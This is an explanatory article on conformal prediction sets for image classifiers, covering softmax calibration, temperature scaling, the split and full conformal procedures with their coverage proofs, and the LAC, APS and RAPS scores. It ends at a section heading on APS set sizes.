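# Conformal prediction sets for image classifiers: coverage guarantees, uncertainty, and attacks on them

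## Image classifiers, their confidence scores, and what a prediction set adds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a trained model's output into a set of possible answers and controls how often that set misses the right one. Given a photograph of an animal, an ordinary image classifier returns "fox squirrel", while a conformal one might return "fox squirrel or marmot", with a guarantee that sets built this way contain the true label for, say, 90% of new images. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998, and a form that works with any already trained network followed in 2002. The guarantee requires that the new images come from the same source as the labelled images used to set up the method. Much of the later research is about what happens when this condition fails, either by accident or because of a deliberate attack.

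### From an image to a list of probabilities

A classifier for K labels is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, whose last layer produces one real number per label. These numbers, z₁ to z_K, are the logits. They can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a further step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A toy classifier with four labels might give an image logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for fox squirrel, marmot, beaver and weasel. The exponentials of these logits are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The predicted label is the one with the largest probability, here fox squirrel, and that probability, 0.64, is the classifier's confidence.

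Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the predicted label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient: an image counts as a success if its true label is anywhere among the five most probable. Researchers in this field mostly measure both on a few public collections:

- ImageNet has 1,000 classes of natural photographs, with about 1.3 million images for training and 50,000 more for validation and testing.
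- ImageNet-V2 is a later test set of 10,000 images, whose makers closely followed the original ImageNet protocol.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each consist of 60,000 small colour images, 32 pixels by 32, in 10 and 100 classes.

*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, had a top-1 accuracy of 78.3% and a top-5 accuracy of 94.0% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, these fell to 67.0% and 87.6%. The top label was therefore wrong for more than one ImageNet image in five, but in nearly three quarters of those cases the right answer was among the next four labels, which a user shown only the top label would not see.

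### How far to trust the probabilities

Softmax probabilities have the mathematical form of a distribution but can differ from the real distribution of labels, as Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*. If a classifier gives 0.64 to fox squirrel and 0.24 to marmot, a user might conclude that marmot has about a one in four chance of being correct, but the softmax formula does not ensure that these numbers match true frequencies.

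The property one would like is probability calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as follows, with Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if it falls short. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test images into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of images:

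ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th bin and n is the number of test images. The ideal ECE is zero. Because ECE uses absolute values, it measures the size of the error but not its direction.

Guo and colleagues compared an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100. The confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, roughly matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. They explain this through the training objective, the negative log-likelihood, which for each image is −log of the probability assigned to the true label. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower this quantity further only by pushing those probabilities towards one. During part of one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the likelihood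 on test images got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularization were all associated with miscalibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

They also popularized the standard repair. Platt scaling, an older technique for two-class problems, replaces the probability σ(z) with σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are two numbers fitted on held-out images. Temperature scaling is its simplest extension to many classes. It divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

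p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

The temperature T is chosen to maximize the likelihood of the true labels on held-out images. A temperature above one flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below one sharpens them. In the toy example, T = 2 lowers the confidence in fox squirrel from 0.64 to 0.46, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.86. The order of the labels doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

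Modern networks can be overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, although for some years the accepted view was that they are generally overconfident and that temperature scaling mostly corrects this. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the newest, including the Vision Transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), were both accurate and well calibrated. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reports that many recent models are underconfident. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports both kinds of error on the same CIFAR-10 test images: a ResNet-110 had an accuracy of 94.6% and an average confidence of 97.1%, while a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with text, had an accuracy of 88.2% and an average confidence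 of 83.4%.

The clearest case for the change comes from Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*. They found systematic underconfidence on ImageNet in three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer they tested (86.2% against 81.8%) and worse calibrated. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference:

| Classifier | Test images | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Source |
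|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

The two groups drew their bins differently, so comparisons within a group are safer than comparisons across them. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the pretraining data or the training recipe. The ImageNet pattern also did not fully carry over to four biomedical datasets, where the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation.

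Temperature scaling is fitted to one batch of held-out images, and Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, note that it is not guaranteed to lower the ECE. It can even raise the ECE when the test images differ from the held-out ones. Hekler and colleagues applied it to EVA and then corrupted the test images with blur, fog and similar damage at five levels of severity. At the two worst levels, the ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher with scaling than without it. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) provides a milder example with brain-tumour scans. The fitted temperatures were all between 0.58 and 0.68 because the classifiers were underconfident on the validation scans, which were easy enough for them to reach 98–99% accuracy. On the harder test scans, the same temperatures made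 the probabilities too sharp. The ECE still improved in eight of nine runs, but two other measures of probability quality stayed level or got slightly worse.

The raw scores still usually carry a fair amount of information about which labels are plausible, though they lack a dependable scale. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that predictions with higher confidence tend to be right more often, even without correction.

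### Returning several labels instead of one

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an image classifier. If the most likely diagnosis is a stomach ache, the doctor will want to know that, but it is at least as important to know whether stomach cancer can be ruled out. The doctor can't determine this from a single best guess with a probability attached. A list of all the diagnoses that remain possible, with some assurance that the true one is on it, would be more useful. Penso makes a similar case for medical imaging, where a human takes the final decision and a short list reduces the number of diagnoses to consider.

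Such a list is a prediction set. Formally it is a function C that assigns to each image x a subset C(x) of the K labels. The user picks an error rate α, for example 0.1, and requires that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

for a new image X with true label Y. The probability on the left is the coverage. It is an average over images: with α = 0.1, the sets may miss the true label for one image in ten, and the formula leaves open which images those are.

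Coverage alone does not make prediction sets useful. A procedure that returns all 1,000 ImageNet labels for every image has 100% coverage but tells the user nothing. One that ignores the image and returns all the labels with 90% probability, and an empty set otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues name two further aims. Sets should be small, because a short list tells the user more. They should also be adaptive, meaning smaller for easy images and larger for hard ones, so that the size of a set indicates how uncertain the classifier is about that image.

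These aims can conflict. Shrinking the sets eventually lowers coverage, and keeping them small can also conflict with adaptiveness, which requires larger sets for harder images. For example, a procedure that always returns the five most probable labels has coverage equal to the classifier's top-5 accuracy. With ResNet-152 on ImageNet, that is 94.0%, above a target of 90%, and five labels out of 1,000 is a short list. But a sharp photograph of a fox squirrel and a blurred shape behind a branch both get five labels, so the user can't tell from the set size which prediction is less certain. An adaptive procedure would return one label for the first image and perhaps twenty for the second. The set of twenty is less specific, but its size warns the user that the second image is hard to classify.

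### Adding labels until their probabilities reach 0.9

The obvious way to build adaptive sets is to add labels in order of softmax probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the naive method. In the toy example the running totals are 0.64, 0.88 and 0.97, so with a target of 0.9 the set contains fox squirrel, marmot and beaver. If the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that label.

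But the method assumes the probabilities are accurate. In the toy example, at T = 0.5 the totals are 0.86 and 0.98, and the set has two labels. At T = 2 they are 0.46, 0.73 and 0.898, which just misses the target, so the set has all four. The image and the ranking of the labels are the same in both cases, but the change in temperature doubles the size of the set. An overconfident classifier will tend to produce sets that are too small and miss the true label too often, while an underconfident one will tend to produce sets that are needlessly large.

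Calibrating the probabilities first, in the sense defined earlier, would not be enough, because that definition concerns only the top label. The naive method needs a property that Kazantsev and colleagues call cumulative mass calibration: the set of top labels whose probabilities sum to at least 1 − α must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The true class probabilities have this property, and usually overshoot a little because the last label added takes the total past the target. A trained classifier need not have it. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to its first, second and third choices on every image, and these choices are right 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The classifier is perfectly calibrated by the earlier definition, but the naive set at a target of 0.9 consists of the first two choices and contains the true label for only 70% of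 images. With 1,000 classes there is far more room for such errors, and the estimates for the many unlikely labels are often especially poor.

Conformal prediction keeps the construction and replaces the stopping point. The user sets aside some labelled images that played no part in training, the calibration set, and checks on them how the sets actually perform. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example: if sets that hold 93% of the estimated probability turn out to contain the true label for 90% of the held-out images, then 93% is the cutoff to use. With a small correction for the limited number of calibration images, this yields a guarantee that holds for any classifier, however poor its probabilities; a poor classifier simply gets larger sets. (The word "calibration" now has two senses. Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities, whereas conformal calibration leaves them alone and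 adjusts the cutoff. Many experiments do the first and then the second.)

Bayesian neural networks and ensembles are older or better-known ways to measure uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and the spread of the resulting predictions indicates how uncertain it is. This requires changes to the training procedure and much more computation. One approximation is to run a single network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. An ensemble trains several copies of a network and combines their predictions, which takes several times the computation of training one. Either approach may well produce better probabilities than a single network, but neither by itself guarantees 90% coverage on a finite sample. Conformal prediction provides that guarantee without retraining, and it can use scores from a Bayesian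 network or an ensemble because it needs only a score for each label.

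## How the coverage guarantee is obtained

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, splits the labelled images into a training set and a calibration set. The coverage guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks.

### The split procedure

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure for an image classifier and suggest a moderate number of calibration images, such as 500. It has four steps:

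1. Set aside n labelled images, (X₁, Y₁) to (Xₙ, Yₙ), that play no part in training the classifier.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a function s(x, y) that is larger the worse label y fits image x. Compute it for every calibration image with its true label: S_i = s(X_i, Y_i).
3. Sort these n scores in increasing order and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
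4. For a new image x, compute the score of each of the K labels and return those that score at most q̂: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

Angelopoulos and colleagues equivalently define q̂ in step 3 as the smallest threshold at which the prediction sets contain the true label for at least k of the n calibration images.

A simple score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label. With n = 19 calibration images and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest calibration score, which is the second largest. In the toy example, where the probabilities were 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, fox squirrel scores 0.36, marmot 0.76, beaver 0.91 and weasel 0.97. If q̂ is 0.80, the prediction set contains fox squirrel and marmot, the labels that score at most 0.80. With n = 1,000, the product is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so q̂ is the 901st smallest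 score.

If the calibration set is too small, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains all K labels. With n = 8 and α = 0.1, for example, the threshold would be the 9th smallest score, but there are only eight. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration images for α = 0.1 and at least 99 for α = 0.01.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee needs one assumption about the data. Write Z_i for the pair (X_i, Y_i), where Z₁ to Zₙ are the calibration pairs and Z_{n+1} is the new image with its unknown true label. The n + 1 pairs are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

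(Z₁, …, Z_{n+1}) and (Z_{σ(1)}, …, Z_{σ(n+1)}) have the same joint distribution.

Someone who received the pairs in shuffled order could then do no better than guess which of them was the new one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that the guarantee requires exchangeable data, which is a weaker condition than independent draws from a single distribution. In most ImageNet experiments, researchers shuffle the 50,000 validation images, calibrate on some of them and test on the rest. The draws are not independent, because an image in the calibration set cannot also be in the test set, but they are exchangeable, because every order of the images is equally likely. Calibration scans from one hospital and test scans from another will usually not be exchangeable, and the guarantee can then fail.

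The argument applies to the scores rather than the images, and exchangeable pairs produce exchangeable scores if the function s is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) gives this condition as the reason for keeping the training and calibration images separate. A network trained on the calibration images would typically assign their true labels higher probabilities than those of new images. The calibration scores would then be too small and the threshold too low, so the sets would miss the true label more often than α allows.

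### The proof

Let S_{n+1} = s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) be the score of the new image with its true label. It cannot be computed at prediction time because Y_{n+1} is unknown, but the proof uses only its rank. By step 4, the prediction set contains the true label exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q̂.

Suppose for now that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal. Let R be the position of S_{n+1} when the scores are sorted in increasing order. Exchangeability makes every order equally likely, so R takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).

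Now compare R with k. If the new score is below q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score, then at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, so R is at most k. If the new score is above q̂, at least k calibration scores are smaller, so R is at least k + 1. The true label is therefore in the set exactly when R ≤ k, and

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) = P(R ≤ k) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The last inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 19 calibration images, there are 20 scores to rank, including the new image's score, which is equally likely to take any position. The set misses the true label only if that score ranks 19th or 20th, so the miss rate is 2/20, or exactly 10%.

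Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the same formula also gives an upper bound:

1 − α ≤ P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

For n = 19 and α = 0.1, the upper bound on coverage is 95%, but the coverage is exactly 90%. For n = 1,000, the bound is 90.1% and the coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The method therefore exceeds its target coverage only because of rounding.

Ties between scores affect only the upper bound. If equal scores are put in random order, R is still equally likely to take any value from 1 to n + 1, and R ≤ k still implies S_{n+1} ≤ q̂, so coverage is at least k/(n + 1). But a new score equal to q̂ counts as covered even if its random position is beyond k, which can push coverage above the upper bound. In the extreme case where every image and label has the same score, every label passes and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues loosely describe the condition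 for the upper bound as sets that grow smoothly with the threshold. A random tie-breaking step can ensure this condition holds, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates, people usually omit it in practice.

The proof also shows why the rule has n + 1 in it. Sorted calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and the new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Only k of the gaps lie below the k-th smallest score, so the coverage is k/(n + 1) and not k/n. If one took the ⌈n(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score instead, then n = 20 would give the 18th score and a coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct rule gives the 19th and 90.5%. With 1,000 images the difference is only between 89.9% and 90.01%. (For n = 19 there happens to be no difference, because 19 × 0.9 = 17.1 also rounds up to 18.)

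The argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy or the shape of the data distribution, so the guarantee holds for any classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which the scores are random noise. The prediction set is then a random selection of labels, just large enough to have the right coverage. On ImageNet with α = 0.1, it would contain about 900 of the 1,000 labels. The guarantee would hold but the sets would be useless, so the method's practical value depends on the score.

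### How coverage varies from one calibration set to the next

The probability in the guarantee is an average over random draws of both the new image and the calibration set. To check it literally, one would repeatedly draw a fresh calibration set, compute the threshold, and test it on one new image. In practice, a user calibrates once and applies the same threshold to thousands of images. The user's long-run coverage is then a fixed number that may be above or below 90%, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu warn that it can be closer to 85%.

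If the images are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the distribution of this number is known exactly. Let F(t) be the probability that the true label of a new image scores at most t. For a given calibration set, the coverage is F(q̂). The values F(S₁) to F(Sₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, and F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of them. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which has

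mean k / (n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The mean is the coverage from the proof. The variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so it takes four times as many calibration images to halve the standard deviation. For α = 0.1:

| Calibration images | Rank k | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage exceeded by 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 77.4% |
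| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 points | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 0.3 points | 89.5% |

The guarantee is valid for n = 19, but it is of limited use to someone who has only those 19 images, because about 42% of such calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 8% give coverage below 80%.

The spread also affects how experimental results should be interpreted. Researchers estimate coverage on a finite number of test images, which adds sampling error. With 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images, the two sources of variation are about equally large and together give a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. A measured coverage of 89% in a single run is therefore no evidence against the guarantee. Careful studies repeat the random split many times and report the average for this reason.

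### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

A user who will calibrate only once may want assurance about their own calibration set. No distribution-free method can promise 90% coverage for every possible calibration set, because a finite sample may happen to contain none of the hard images. What a method can do is limit how often this goes wrong. The user picks a second number β, for example 0.1, and requires that

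P(coverage of the calibration set drawn ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − β.

The probability here is over the draw of the calibration set alone. With α = β = 0.1, at least 90% of calibration sets must give coverage of at least 90%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this calibration-conditional validity.

The way to obtain it is to use a higher rank j in place of k. Coverage falls short of 1 − α exactly when q̂ is below the true (1 − α)-quantile of the scores, the point that a new score stays under with probability 1 − α. This happens if at least j of the n calibration scores lie below that point. Each does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the chance of a shortfall is

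P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ j),

and the user takes the smallest j for which this is at most β. Statisticians had long used the same calculation for what they call distribution-free tolerance limits.

Two cruder versions replace the binomial probability with a formula. Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that split conformal prediction comes close to the stricter guarantee without any modification. His proof, which Bian and Barber restate in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. Turned into a rule for the threshold, it raises the target level from 1 − α to

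1 − α + √(ln(1/β) / (2n)).

The correction from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the variance, so it is as large for α = 0.01 as for α = 0.1, even though rarer events vary less. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and gives a level of 1 − α + √(2α ln(1/β)/n) + 2 ln(1/β)/n.

Long and colleagues compared these rules on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 and one minus the label's probability as the score. In each of 1,000 trials they drew 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random for calibration and measured coverage on the other 49,000, with α = β = 0.1. The ranks in the table follow from the formulas, and the other columns are their results:

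| Rule for the threshold | Rank among 1,000 scores | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split rule | 901 | 90.1% | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| Exact binomial | 913 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| Bernstein | 927 | 92.7% | 99.6% | 2.4 |
| Hoeffding | 935 | 93.4% | 100% | 2.7 |

The standard rule's average coverage was on target, and a little over half of the calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage, close to the 52% that the Beta distribution predicts. Moving up 12 ranks was enough to meet the stricter guarantee and enlarged the average set by only 0.2 labels. The Bernstein and Hoeffding rules overshoot because their formulas are only upper bounds on the binomial probability. There seems to be little reason to use them when a computer can evaluate the exact condition.

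The exact rule also works with fewer images. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it gives a finite threshold from n = 29, compared with 170 for Hoeffding and 172 for Bernstein. The minimum is 29 because even the largest calibration score is too low if all n scores lie below the true quantile. This happens with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. For α = 0.01, the minimum rises to 299 for the exact rule, 15,178 for Hoeffding and 1,712 for Bernstein.

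Long and colleagues also tested an approach from distributionally robust optimization, which plans for the worst case among distributions close to the observed data. The approach adds a fixed margin to the ordinary quantile of the scores. Proving that a margin is large enough requires knowing the density of the scores, which is usually unknown, so in practice people tune the margin. A margin of 0.02 met the 90% target in 90.6% of trials, with an average of 2.3 labels per set. A margin of 0.03 raised the share to 96.5%, but in 6% of trials the threshold exceeded 1, the largest possible score, so every prediction set contained all 1,000 labels. Including those trials, the average set had 63 labels. On this task, the exact binomial rule gave smaller sets and has a proven guarantee. The margin is most useful when there are too few calibration images for the rank-based rules to return a finite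 threshold.

### Full conformal prediction

Images set aside for calibration cannot also be used to train the classifier. The original form of the method, from the 1998 paper "Learning by transduction" by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, avoids this split but has to fit a new model for every prediction. In 1999, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk gave the method its now-standard rank-based form. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman proposed the split version to avoid this refitting, at first for predicting numbers, and called it "inductive". Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the general theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

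The original form now has the name full conformal prediction. Given n labelled images and a new image x, it goes through all K labels in turn. For each candidate label y it

1. adds the pair (x, y) to the n labelled images, as if y were known to be correct;
2. fits the classifier on all n + 1 pairs;
3. computes the scores of all n + 1 pairs with this classifier;
4. admits y if its score is at most the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the other n scores.

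When the candidate is the true label, the n + 1 pairs are exchangeable. If the fitting procedure gives the same classifier whatever the order of the pairs, their scores are exchangeable too, and the argument about ranks applies as before. The classifier has trained on the new pair as well as the labelled images, so training does not favour either. The method uses every labelled image both to fit the classifier and to set the threshold.

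Split conformal prediction almost automatically guarantees coverage for the data in hand, but full conformal prediction does not. Bian and Barber proved that, without further assumptions, the coverage of full conformal prediction given a particular dataset can be arbitrarily bad. Liang and Barber later showed that the guarantee does hold if the fitting procedure is stable, meaning roughly that one additional example hardly changes the fitted model. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026), which recounts both results, proposes a method for models trained on a stream of data. If the draws are independent, the method's coverage given the data seen so far is at least 1 − 2α, minus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. With α = 0.1, this lower bound is about 80% when n is large, considerably weaker than the guarantee from split conformal prediction.

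The other drawback is computation. ImageNet requires 1,000 fits for every test image, which is infeasible for a deep network. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu reduced the computation by keeping the network fixed. They used CLIP, a model pretrained on images with text, to turn each image into a vector, and refitted only a linear classifier on these vectors. Even so, they estimate that fitting the classifier by gradient descent, the usual method, would take about 500 seconds per ImageNet image. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images would take more than nine months.

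They first save time by using linear discriminant analysis, which computes a linear classifier directly from the mean vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Adding a single example changes this matrix in a simple way, so a standard formula can update its inverse without recomputing it from scratch. This reduced the time to about 0.33 seconds per image.

The second way to reduce computation is to skip unlikely labels. CLIP can score a label without training examples by comparing the image with a text such as "an image of a husky". A first conformal step uses these scores to discard unlikely labels with an error rate of 0.5%, and full conformal prediction examines the remaining labels with an error rate of 9.5%. The combined procedure misses the true label only if one of the steps does, so its error rate is at most 10%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu call this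 targeted full conformal prediction. It took about 30 milliseconds per ImageNet image on one A100 graphics processor and used up to 16 gigabytes of memory.

They compared it with split conformal prediction on 11 image datasets. Each had an average of 16 labelled images per class, and the split methods used half of these for fitting and half for calibration. The table shows averages over the datasets and 50 random draws at α = 0.1:

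| Method | Mean coverage | Runs with coverage of at least 89.5% | Mean set size | Median set size | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, gradient descent | 90.7% | 77.1% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 64.0% |
| Split, discriminant analysis | 90.8% | 71.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 69.4% |
| Full, discriminant analysis | 90.1% | 77.6% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 69.3% |
| Targeted full, discriminant analysis | 90.7% | 81.8% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 68.1% |

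With the same kind of classifier, avoiding the split reduced the mean set size from 2.7 to 2.2 labels. But splitting the data requires fitting the classifier only once, which makes gradient descent practical, and this also brings the mean down to 2.2. Avoiding the split then still gives a smaller median set size and somewhat steadier coverage. The targeted version's high share of valid runs is partly due to its slight over-coverage, which arises because the two error rates add up only in the worst case.

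On ImageNet itself, the targeted method returned a single label for 46.7% of images, against 36.9% for the split method with gradient descent, but its average set was larger (2.5 labels against 2.3). At α = 0.05 the averages were 5.7 and 4.2. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu attribute the large sets to the refitting, which makes every candidate label look more plausible because the classifier has just trained on it. There was also little instability in coverage to remove, because sixteen images per class add up to 16,000 on ImageNet, and half of them are enough to bring the standard deviation down to about a third of a percentage point.

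The method had trouble when labels were scarce, which is when it should be most useful. With four labelled images per class, the targeted version's average coverage on ten of the datasets was 88.2%, below the 90% target. The formal guarantee does not cover the fast update, which estimates one stabilizing term from the labelled images alone and so does not treat the new pair quite like the others. But recomputing the classifier from scratch for every candidate gave practically the same coverage, 88.3%, so this shortcut does not seem to explain the shortfall. The rank argument rules out a lasting shortfall when the data are exchangeable and the fit treats all pairs alike, so one of these conditions presumably failed. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu leave the cause to future work.

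## Scores that turn class probabilities into prediction sets

The nonconformity score determines how large the prediction sets are and which images get the large ones. Most work on image classifiers uses one of three scores, all computed from the softmax probabilities. Below, p(y) is the probability the classifier gives to label y for image x.

### Three scores and one image

The least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC), which Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman published in 2019, uses one minus the label's probability:

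s_LAC(x, y) = 1 − p(y)

A label enters the set if its own probability is at least 1 − q̂, whatever the probabilities of the other labels. (Some papers call the same score HPS or LAS.)

Adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed in 2020, are the conformal version of the naive method. They rank the labels from most to least probable, and a label's score is the running total at that label. If ρ(x, y) is the total probability of all labels more probable than y, then

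s_APS(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + p(y)

Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), from Angelopoulos and colleagues, add a penalty for low-ranked labels. With o(x, y) for the rank of label y, the score is

s_RAPS(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + p(y) + λ · max(0, o(x, y) − k_reg)

The first k_reg labels carry no penalty, and each rank after that adds λ. With λ = 0, RAPS is the same as APS.

Suppose a classifier with five labels gives an image the probabilities in the second column:

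| Label | Probability | LAC score | APS score | RAPS score (λ = 0.1, k_reg = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Fox | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| Wolf | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Lynx | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

With a threshold of 0.80, LAC keeps cat and dog. With a threshold of 0.93, APS keeps cat, dog and fox. With a threshold of 0.95, RAPS keeps cat and dog, because the penalty pushes fox to 1.12. These thresholds are invented, and comparing them with one another would be meaningless. Each score has its own scale and gets its own threshold from the calibration set. A RAPS threshold can even exceed one. (The pseudocode of Angelopoulos and colleagues takes the k-th largest calibration score as the threshold, but this is a slip. Their definition requires the k-th smallest.)

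If the classifier's probabilities were the true ones, LAC would give the smallest possible average set size for a given coverage. Admitting label y for image x adds one label to the total size and p(y) to the expected coverage. Admitting the most probable image-label pairs across all images therefore reaches 90% coverage with the fewest labels, and LAC does this by applying a single cutoff to p(y).

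LAC keeps sets small by leaving out labels that add little coverage, but on a hard image that can be all of them. If an image has ten labels with probability 0.1 each, every label has a LAC score of 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80, so the set is empty. APS with a threshold of 0.93 returns nine of the ten labels, which shows the classifier's uncertainty much more clearly.

### What the random term does

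The original APS score also has a random element. It multiplies the last term by a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each image:

s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u · p(y)

We can see why by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per label, each as long as the label's probability. In the example, cat occupies 0 to 0.55, dog 0.55 to 0.80, and so on. A label's score is a random point in its segment. If the probabilities are correct, the true label is dog in 25% of such cases, and its score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.80. The same goes for the other labels, so the true label's score is uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for every image, so a threshold of 0.9 would give exactly 90% coverage for each image separately. Romano, Sesia and Candès designed APS with this in mind. A real classifier's probabilities are wrong, so only the guarantee of average coverage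 remains.

In the example, with the threshold held at 0.93, the random term matters only for wolf. Wolf's score is 0.92 + 0.05u, which is at most 0.93 when u is at most 0.2, so the set has four labels with probability 20% and three otherwise. The term never affects more than one label per image, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider it of little practical importance. It is used to match the target coverage exactly. If sets of k labels would cover 91% and sets of k − 1 would cover 89%, choosing between them with equal probability gives 90%.

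Without the random term, even an easy image can get an empty set. If the top label has probability 0.97, its APS score is also 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.93, so the set is empty. With the random term, the label is included about 96% of the time. The version without randomization in Angelopoulos and colleagues avoids empty sets by also including the label at which the cumulative probability passes the threshold. This version would keep wolf in the example, and its coverage is slightly above the target.

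### Why APS sets were so large on ImageNet

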